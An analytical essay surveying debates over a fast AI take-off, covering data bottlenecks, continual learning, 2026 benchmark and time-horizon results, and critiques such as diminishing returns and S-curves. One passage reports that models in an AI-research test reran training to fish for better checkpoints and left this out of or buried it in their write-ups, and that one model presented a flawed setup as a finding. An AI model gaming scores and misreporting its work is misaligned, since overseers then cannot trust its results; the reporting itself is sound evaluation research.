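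The experiment supports Reed because the closed version learned almost nothing. But it supports his opponents more, because about five well-chosen digits were enough. The program's task was easy because the right rule was always among the 11,250 it could consider, whereas a drug company or a restaurant has no such list. Zenil and colleagues don't rule out machines improving themselves, but they say this requires a process that proposes explicit theories and tests them against something independent. They say that leading AI developers already use such methods.

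### Can a better learner make do with less?

The most detailed reply is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm that produced it can learn Go from scratch. Similarly, human brains evolved among hunters on the savanna but can now learn string theory. So an automated researcher would have to invent an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, rather than practise every job in the data centre. Companies could then gather the few examples the algorithm needed for each job within months.

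This is a strong answer to the claim that AI needs millions of examples of everything. People show that efficient learning is possible, although the usual example overstates how efficiently they learn. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, mentions that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than a self-driving car needs. But the teenager has already spent some sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do.

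Reed replies that efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data. He also doubts that an isolated researcher could tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Forethought answers that AI companies have at least one real job in-house, which is AI research. They can see where an AI fails at research and train it on those tasks, and they will have some tasks from other fields for checking. Reed accepts that programming is an exception to his argument because a company like Anthropic is its own customer. The remaining doubt is whether an algorithm that learns well from digital tasks will also learn well on a factory floor. It is encouraging that the same basic network design has worked for text, sound and images, but all of these were available as large collections of data.

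In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) doubts that automated researchers could discover the algorithm for human-like learning. They would lack the basic learning ability of a child, and he doubts that running a million of them would make up for that. The plan isn't impossible, since people can invent machines that do what they can't, as the Wright brothers did with flight. But research itself requires learning from experience, so lacking this ability could hold the automated researchers back.

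Patel also notes that AI companies pay for training in skills such as using Excel, which an automated AI researcher would hardly need. He infers that the companies don't expect their models to learn such skills on the job. The companies may also just want to sell a useful product before the better algorithm arrives. Still, if training on code and mathematics transferred easily to office work, they would have less reason to pay for this extra training.

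Forethought accepts that data will slow AI progress in two ways. First, current models understand their own design largely because people have written millions of posts and programs about it. Nobody will have written about a new design that an AI invents, so the next AI may understand it less well. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Second, companies now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their skills. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to construct better examples itself, which is possible but harder. Forethought also allows that a lack of data could delay when AI can match people at AI research, because there are few records of skills like judging well which experiments to run.

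According to Forethought, these handicaps would make every step longer by a similar proportion, so progress would still accelerate. Suppose that without them the first step would take 12 months and each later step half as long as the one before. If every step takes 50 percent longer, ten steps take 36 months instead of 24. If instead each new system has to work in the economy for three months before anyone can improve on it, ten steps take 54 months, and no step can take less than three months, as with the chip factory in the speed explosion. Forethought's argument therefore works for a proportional delay but not for a fixed one.

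A second essay from the same organisation, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), proves a general version of this point. Growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time each round of the loop takes shrinks towards zero. It can still be faster than exponential if the gain per round keeps rising. For example, four three-month rounds that multiplied some ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16 would increase it 1,024-fold in a year. So take-off could still be very fast even if each round required deployment, provided a few months of it were enough each time.

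### An explosion through deployment

Patel has described how deployment itself could make AI improve quickly. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argues that people are useful mainly because they learn on the job, which language models don't do. He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about it. A beginner couldn't learn to play Charlie Parker from these notes, however good they were.

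If models could keep learning while they worked, their copies could pool what they learned. Ten thousand copies that each did a different accounting job for a month would together gain more than 800 years of experience. Patel calls the possible result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and says it might happen even if AI never gets good at designing its own successors. Reed cites Patel as thinking such deployment is necessary, but Patel presented it only as a possibility.

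As with robots that share what they learn, pooling doesn't speed up slow results, such as the outcome of a tax audit two years later. Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot, but he doubts the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed.

The gains also depend on how much jobs have in common. A biologist told Patel that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a network could easily learn this. Patel thinks this misses the point, because the laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and nobody would build a training program for every small task in every laboratory. A worker who learns from a few corrections doesn't need one. What an AI learned about one laboratory's slides might be of little use elsewhere,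 but it could learn the next laboratory's slides in the same way.

Opinions differ on when models will learn this way. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as something that didn't yet work. Others think he exaggerates its importance. The essay *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* argues that even models that never learned on the job could transform the economy, because people would reorganise their work around what the models can do.

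Reed doubts that the necessary data would come quickly even if companies tried hard to collect it. He told Transformer that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, an AI company would need months of recordings just to begin. He said the first attempt would fail, and people would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. Tom Davidson of Forethought answered that "the market economy will find a way", since AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data. But Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments that teach models to resist attacks, said there are only so many top experts to hire, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

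If Patel is right about deployment, a take-off would also be harder to keep secret. He points out in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from their users, a company that delayed release by four months would lose four months of learning, and a competitor with a weaker model could catch up by releasing it sooner. Companies would then have a strong reason to deploy their best systems publicly.

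## What do tests of current AI show about its need for context?

If today's AI lacks context, it should be improving much faster at some kinds of work than at others. Progress should be fast on tasks that come with nearly everything needed to do them and whose results a program can check, such as proving a stated theorem. It should be slow where success depends on local knowledge, such as why a company's software contains a strange workaround, or on judgement that no program can score. Reed's argument about the supply of problems leads to much the same prediction.

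Results from 2026 fit the first half of this prediction very well but the second half less well, because models sometimes failed even when they had the context they needed.

### Proofs and rewritten programs

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but until September 2026 nobody had written out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents then did so in 11 days under one researcher. In November, Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2 did the same in 30 hours, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026). The first version was already public by then, which may have made the second easier.

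*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the company Axiom Math, presents a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof that the list of these groups is complete runs to about 15,000 pages, and specialists had worried that the understanding needed to read it would be lost when its authors died. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, completed the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

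Published proofs leave out steps that other specialists are expected to see, so the agents probably had to supply much unwritten background. That counts against the claim that machines can't acquire such background from text. But mathematicians had already found both arguments, and the agents could use a proof checker to learn at once whether a step was valid. People still had to confirm that the formal statements meant what mathematicians mean by them. This is quick for Fermat's theorem, which can be stated in one line, but takes longer for the classification because its statement includes 26 exceptional groups, each with its own definition.

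Software offers similar conditions when a working version already exists. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript-running program Bun, describes moving about 535,000 lines of it to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The old program settled most questions about what the new one should do, and tests could show where the two behaved differently. Bun's developers had already spent years learning what users wanted from it, so nobody had to work that out during the rewrite.

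Success is also easy to judge in games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models struggled to beat the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, but that six months later the best models won more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

### Ordinary work at a research group

Epoch AI, the research group that publishes *The Epoch Brief*, also tests models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would set for a human employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

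A score of 65 percent is still a failure, because if a report has 20 requirements and the model meets 13, somebody has to find and fix the other seven, and may not save much time. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones, as the context critique predicts. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

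The next round, in November, again tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. We would expect this if the models mainly lacked local knowledge, because a contractor also starts without knowing how Epoch does things.

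Other failures are harder to blame on missing context. In October, Epoch asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style, but the result was cluttered. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as a key finding about the models it was testing. A careful researcher with no knowledge of Epoch would have suspected the setup. In November, models preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own drafts would not have helped much.

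The coding company Cognition tests a narrower kind of judgement. Its FrontierCode 2.0, launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. A maintainer may reject code that works because it duplicates something elsewhere in the project or will be hard to change later. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November. Models have plenty of code to learn from and can run what they write, so this score suggests that meeting a project's standards is a separate difficulty. But Cognition has turned those standards into something developers can measure and perhaps train on, and other tasks that now depend on judgement may soon have usable checks too.

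### Tests of AI research

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which models tried to match a recent human discovery they had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips and a strong existing method to improve on. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the answer.

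On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye accounted for the extra time and excluded improvements that the rules didn't allow, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved almost nothing. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

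That is misleading because chance alone can raise the best score. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about one and a half points above the average. Both models wrote in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores, but Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

Owen and Bye also tested models that had information about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorised details of the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 had the paper's full text in a separate run. None of these models matched the original result.

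This is strong evidence that a lack of information was not the only problem, because the models had the main idea and could measure their progress by running experiments. A context critic could correctly reply that a paper leaves out much of the know-how needed to make a method work, but a human researcher also has to fill those gaps by trial and error, and the models had a large budget for it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both sets of results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show a gap between running experiments and producing research that experts accept. Many automated tests would not detect this gap. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*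 likewise objects that the usual tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results.

These failures at whole research projects have not stopped AI from speeding up AI research, because people can supply the missing judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's work from the inside and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

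### How much is local knowledge worth?

METR is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's original method assumes that a model's odds of success on a task that takes a person t hours are

(h / t)ᵇ

Here h is the time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has even odds of completing a 27-hour task. On a task of just under 7 hours, its odds of success are 4 to 1, so it succeeds 80 percent of the time.

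*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. METR needed the new tasks because the ones used in the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

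The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves, however, could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

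A time horizon also depends on which people METR times. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, had contractors solve problems in METR's own software that its maintainers had also solved. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so a time horizon is closer to a measure of how long work takes people who are new to a project.

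The comparison covered only a few problems in one organisation's code, and the maintainers may also have been better programmers. Still, it gives a rough idea of how much context helps. If the same factor of 5 to 18 applied to a horizon of 27 hours, the horizon would shrink to between 1.5 and 5.4 hours of a maintainer's work. That is a large reduction, but if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 5 amounts to a delay of about 8 months and a factor of 18 to about 15 months.

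This calculation assumes that the ratio stays the same as tasks get longer. If the ratio doubled every year, the horizon in maintainers' time would grow fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and the delay would keep increasing. So the context critique needs evidence that the gap is widening, not just that it exists.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and its performance inside companies is widening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons, the lengths of task AI can complete at a given success rate. He sets those inferred from benchmarks against figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June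 and October than the benchmark trend.

This is the best support here for the second half of the critique's prediction, but the comparison is indirect. Naam derives the benchmark horizons from models' scores on Epoch's index, while internal horizons depend on which jobs employees choose to hand over. A few months is also a short period for establishing a trend.

METR's trials with software developers provide more direct evidence. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to do 246 tasks in large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed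 it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The slowdown was greater on tasks that the developers knew well, which fits the context critique. A developer who already knows where a fault lies gains little from an AI assistant that has to search for it, and loses time correcting suggestions that break the project's unwritten rules. Becker and colleagues list such rules among several likely causes of the slowdown, along with unreliable AI output and too much optimism about AI's usefulness.

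METR began another trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new recruits took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect. The trial probably understates the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR therefore decided to change the trial's design.

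The returning developers had at least as much local knowledge as before, so that knowledge can't have been a fixed obstacle. Newer tools may have been better at finding relevant information in a project's files, or more reliable at work that needed little local knowledge, but we can't determine which from the trials.

### Context, checks and practice

The uneven results have at least three possible explanations. A model may lack context, meaning information about the particular situation. It may have no way to check whether a draft is good. Or it may have been trained on too few examples of such work. Writing a formal proof usually involves none of these problems, but deciding whom to promote in a company usually involves all three. Much of the relevant information is in colleagues' heads, nobody finds out for a year or more whether the choice was right, and managers don't publish their deliberations.

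The explanations imply different speeds for a take-off. A company can give a model access to its files in a day, but asking all the employees what they know takes longer. Recording training data takes time, and replacing a missing check may take even longer if the only real test of a decision is how it turns out.

The table gives a rough classification of the work discussed so far, together with two of METR's November tests.

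| Work | Context supplied? | Automatic check during the work? | Much related training data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complete |
| Rewriting Bun | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Complete |
| Improving a training method with the SDPO paper supplied | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Fell short of the paper's result |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Yes | No | Yes | Worse than people |
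| Designing a graphic in Epoch's style | Yes, as examples | No | Some | Below the employee standard |
| Writing code a maintainer would accept | Partly | Partly | Yes | 49.1 percent for the best model |
| Designing new AI evaluations for METR | Partly | No | Some | None useful to METR's staff |

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A lack of local knowledge doesn't explain this result very well, because the whole argument is on the page. Nor does a shortage of related text, because models are trained on a great deal of philosophy. The task does, however, lack an agreed way to check an answer.

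Reinforcement learning makes this explanation more plausible, because developers have no easy way to reward a wise judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work whose results are harder to verify, because most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics.

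The SDPO test doesn't fit this explanation, however. The models had a score to aim at and still fell short, partly because they exploited noise in the score. A check isn't enough if a model can pass it without doing the work, or if each use takes hours of computing. A proof checker takes far less computing to run and is much harder to fool.

The lack of a check also doesn't seem to prevent progress. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving too on tasks that are hard to score. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to verify, partly because skills carry over from work that is easy to verify. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

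Todd's distinction is important because most of the tests above measure how good models are at one moment, while the critique makes a prediction about speed. On Epoch's office work, Fable 5.1 scored 65 percent in October and Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent in November, which suggests rapid progress if the two rounds are comparable. But GPT-6.2 Astra got the same 65 percent as GPT-6 Astra, so it would be rash to infer a trend.

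### An experiment that could separate them

None of the work in the table combines a good check with missing context, so we can't tell from these results how far a check makes up for missing context. An experiment could vary the two separately. Several companies could each provide some changes they recently made to private software, for a total of 50 tasks. A model would attempt every task with neither context nor a check, with context only, with a check only, and with both.

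In the conditions with context, the model gets old code reviews, internal discussions and a maintainer's answers to 20 questions. In the conditions with a check, it can submit up to ten drafts and receive a verdict on whether a maintainer would accept each one. Other maintainers then grade the final versions without knowing which condition produced them. Each attempt uses a fresh copy of the model, which has no memory of the other attempts. Trials with people can't easily use this design because a developer who has done a task once remembers the solution.

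The numbers below are invented, but they show how the results would differ if a single explanation were correct.

| Condition | Context is the main problem | Lack of a check is the main problem | Lack of training data is the main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% accepted | 30% | 30% |
| Context only | 65% | 35% | 35% |
| Check only | 35% | 65% | 35% |
| Both | 70% | 70% | 40% |

To test the third explanation directly, half of the tasks could use a common programming language and the other half a new one with a complete manual but almost no existing programs. If training data matter most, the model should do much better in the common language in all four conditions. Contractors should also attempt some of the tasks, with and without the maintainers' material. Their results would show how much of the 5-to-18-fold gap comes from information a company can hand over, and how much from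 years of working on the project.

Checks complicate the test because they also give the model some context. When a model learns that a maintainer rejected its draft, it also learns something about what the maintainer wants. The experimenters can limit this by answering only yes or no. Ten such answers can distinguish at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities, far fewer than a few pages of explanation can. The experimenters should also record whether the model improves its work or merely keeps guessing until a maintainer accepts a draft.

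The experiment would be feasible. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs with 18 models on a single research problem. Some of those runs lasted eight days on eight powerful chips. The proposed experiment needs 200 runs for each model, most of them much shorter. The main demand would be on the maintainers' time. Judging 200 final versions and up to 1,000 drafts, at 15 minutes each, would take them about 300 hours. Fifty tasks per condition would be enough to detect a difference as large as that between 30 and 65 percent, but not one of a few percentage points.

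This design tests only a check that the model can use while it works. The lack of a check may do more harm during training, when it leaves developers with nothing to reward. To test that, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same projects, giving one copy maintainers' verdicts on its attempts and the other finished examples without verdicts. Both copies would then work on unfamiliar projects without verdicts. If the first copy did clearly better, it would have learned judgement that carries over to new places, and AI companies would not have to collect separate feedback for every workplace.

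## How does this critique compare with other arguments against a fast take-off?

Many people doubt a fast take-off for reasons that don't involve bodies, culture or feedback from the world. Some think that each improvement to AI will be harder to find than the last. Others expect AI progress to level off, as other kinds of growth have, or think the world can't build chips and power stations fast enough. Some of these arguments imply a ceiling, a level that machine intelligence will never pass, and others imply only a delay. A ceiling just above the human level would rule out the Singularity, but a delay of thirty years would be compatible with Chalmers's conclusion.

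### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then keep accelerating until it was hundreds or thousands of times the human level. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the shallow, easily fooled fish are caught first and the deeper, shrewder ones remain. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

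Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would have the same trouble, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. He is right, but the speed of progress also depends on the amount of research, which can grow. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose about eighteenfold, but the number still doubled about every two years because companies kept adding money and labour. Thorstad calls this growth in effort unsustainable, and for human researchers it probably is. In Good's loop, however, machines supply the labour, and each improvement increases that supply.

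The drug figures also reflect the fact that a new drug now has to compete with good existing ones, and that regulators ask for larger trials than they did in the 1950s. Better ideas would not remove either requirement, so part of the apparent shortage of ideas is a shortage of evidence, which is a problem of context.

Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But whether the gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds against any given opponent by roughly ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

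Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad answers that one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the thesis will hold over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computing machine, so intelligence and design ability are different.

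Drew McDermott, who had pointed out that shrinking gains can reach a limit, also objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that a method needs to extend only a little, from AI to AI+, because later systems would find new methods. He also thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting the possibilities of computation. That is a good reason to doubt a ceiling near the human level, but it isn't a reason to expect each step to be quick.

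Steep enough diminishing returns can put a ceiling on intelligence. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. If a team with intelligence 1 has built an AI with intelligence 2, that AI has twice the team's ability but can design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as the one the team designed. Its successor therefore has intelligence of about 2.8, a gain of about 40 percent. The next gain is 19 percent, and intelligence converges on 4.

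This calculation assumes that every generation works for the same amount of time and that none builds on the last design. If each generation had twice as long, the series would converge to 8. A machine that could keep working would eventually exceed these limits.

### Brakes and S-curves

Microsoft's Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that Kurzweil's date of 2045 was much too early. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) lays out their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software, which people could get by understanding the brain in detail, copying brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought understanding would come slowly because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

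Kurzweil replied in the same magazine (*Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, 2011) that the genome is far too small to hold a separate design for every brain circuit, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns.

Language models didn't depend on a detailed theory of the brain, so the brake on neuroscience hardly slowed AI. A similar brake may still slow the sciences that people hope AI will transform. Cells are just as complex when a machine studies them, and the machine may need more and more measurements for each further advance.

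The physicist Theodore Modis predicts a ceiling. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth never stays exponential. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply faster as their number rises, but more slowly as the grass runs out. Their number follows the logistic curve

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint, this S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. By the time X reaches 13 percent of M, the exponential is 15 percent too high, which is enough for people to notice. Growth then has a factor of only seven or eight to go. American oil production had begun to change society when it was at about 7 percent of its ceiling, so a factor of 14 remained. Modis concludes that any trend already having a serious effect on society has about one order of magnitude left at most.

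Kurzweil accepts that single technologies follow S-curves but expects new ones to take over. Modis answers that the whole chain then forms a larger S-curve, which levels off too. Even if that is true, we can't determine from the data where it will level off. A process at 1 percent of its ceiling differs from an exponential by only 1 percent, and by even less earlier in its growth. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), their long dispute is almost entirely about whether the curve is an exponential or the middle of an S. Much of Kurzweil's data came from Modis's early research.

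S-curve forecasts have a mixed record. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth is slowing, much as it would on an S-curve. But Modis thought that internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of Americans and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union, and more than nine in ten people in both places now use the internet.

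Modis has had similar trouble with AI. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) counted historical milestones and noted that an exponential trend would have brought five new ones since his study twenty years earlier, but none had appeared. He expected the next around 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) listed AI as a milestone of 2023, comparable to the internet, and put the next at about 2050. He treats all milestones as equally important and infers how much complexity each one added from the time until the next. He says everything before the Renaissance fits a plain exponential, so his claim that change is now at its peak depends on a few recent dates.

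The S-curve argument doesn't depend on any particular view of intelligence. Modis would expect AI to reach a ceiling just as he expects oil production or rabbit populations to. Someone making the context critique has to name the resource that runs short, which makes that critique easier to test.

### Walsh's six arguments

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that it would lead to runaway growth in intelligence. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six arguments for this doubt. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had published nearly the same arguments a year earlier, though he leaned towards expecting a Singularity. He answered all six in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017).

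Walsh uses Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but still can't play chess. He then gives a brief version of the context critique, that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and a faster clock may not be a short cut. Yampolskiy objects that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years, and that an old processor too slow for live speech recognition can do it if we speed it up. But that processor would already be running the right program, which the dog lacks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions better replies. A machine may have more powerful mental representations than people as well as more speed, and a fast copy of a human brain would start with human abilities.

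Walsh next denies that the human level is a special point at which runaway growth begins. Yampolskiy replies by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, under which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. But a very simple machine with unlimited memory can also be universal, so this doesn't single out human intelligence. A better reply is that people do most AI research today, so a machine that matched them at it could greatly increase the amount of research, whatever its other abilities.

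Walsh's third argument is that skill at a task differs from skill at improving one's own intelligence. Walsh considers it among his strongest, and Yampolskiy calls it probably the strongest of the six. Walsh pointed out that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech, but this had done nothing to improve deep learning itself, and people had made all the improvements. The example is now out of date, because language models can write and test training code, and Claude does more than a quarter of the steps in developing its successor. The distinction still matters for the steps that people do.

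On diminishing returns, Walsh notes that if each gain is half the last, total intelligence never more than doubles. Yampolskiy answers with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms shrink although its sum grows without limit. The sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, however, so the series is a poor model of an explosion unless each step also takes much less time than the one before.

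The last two arguments concern physical and mathematical limits. No machine can send a signal faster than light or solve an undecidable problem, and once a program plays checkers perfectly, more intelligence can't improve its results. Yampolskiy replies that the physical limits may be far above human abilities and that a superintelligence doesn't need to solve unsolvable problems. I. J. Good's machine could surpass every human long before it reached these limits, so they have little bearing on the speed of a take-off.

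### Chips, factories and other bottlenecks

An AI company could run a million automated researchers and still be short of computing power for their experiments. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and needs 1,000 of them for a week to test an idea. It can test 100 ideas a week, whether a thousand or a million researchers propose them. Better researchers would choose better ideas and learn more from small tests, but they couldn't skip the tests entirely.

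More efficient software eases this limit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the computing needed for a given result falls to about a third every year. At that rate, the company's chips could run 300 of the same tests a week after one year. If its models also became three times as large and needed three times as much computing to train, the number of tests would fall back to 100 a week.

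The supply of chips is also growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows 3.75-fold a year, combining a 1.5-fold gain from cheaper hardware with a 2.5-fold gain from higher spending. Better algorithms bring the growth in effective computing to about tenfold a year. Even if computing is a bottleneck, growth this fast would still allow very fast progress, although spending can't keep rising at that rate for long.

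Economists argue more broadly that intelligence is one input among several. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mines, factories, specialised machines and a lot of energy, and that nobody could make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. Even a machine that already knew everything people know would face this limit. The context critique overlaps with this argument, since laboratories and institutions are slow inputs too, but it adds that a machine may need contact with the world to become capable.

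The table compares the arguments.

| Argument | What it assumes about intelligence | What would refute it | Ceiling or delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Each gain takes more research than the last | Faster progress over several generations without a matching rise in research effort | Usually a delay; a ceiling if the gains shrink fast enough |
| Complexity brake | Building it requires a science of the mind, which gets steadily harder | Human-level AI without such a science | Delay |
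| S-curves | It grows like other natural processes | Growth far beyond the predicted level | Ceiling |
| Computing for experiments | Researchers can't judge ideas without large tests | Rapid progress with a fixed stock of chips | Delay |
| Economic bottlenecks | It can't replace the other inputs | Total output rising nearly as fast as the automated part | Delay |
| Speed and skill are not self-improvement | Doing tasks well differs from improving the mind that does them | AI that repeatedly finds better learning methods by itself | Delay, or a ceiling if it never learns to |
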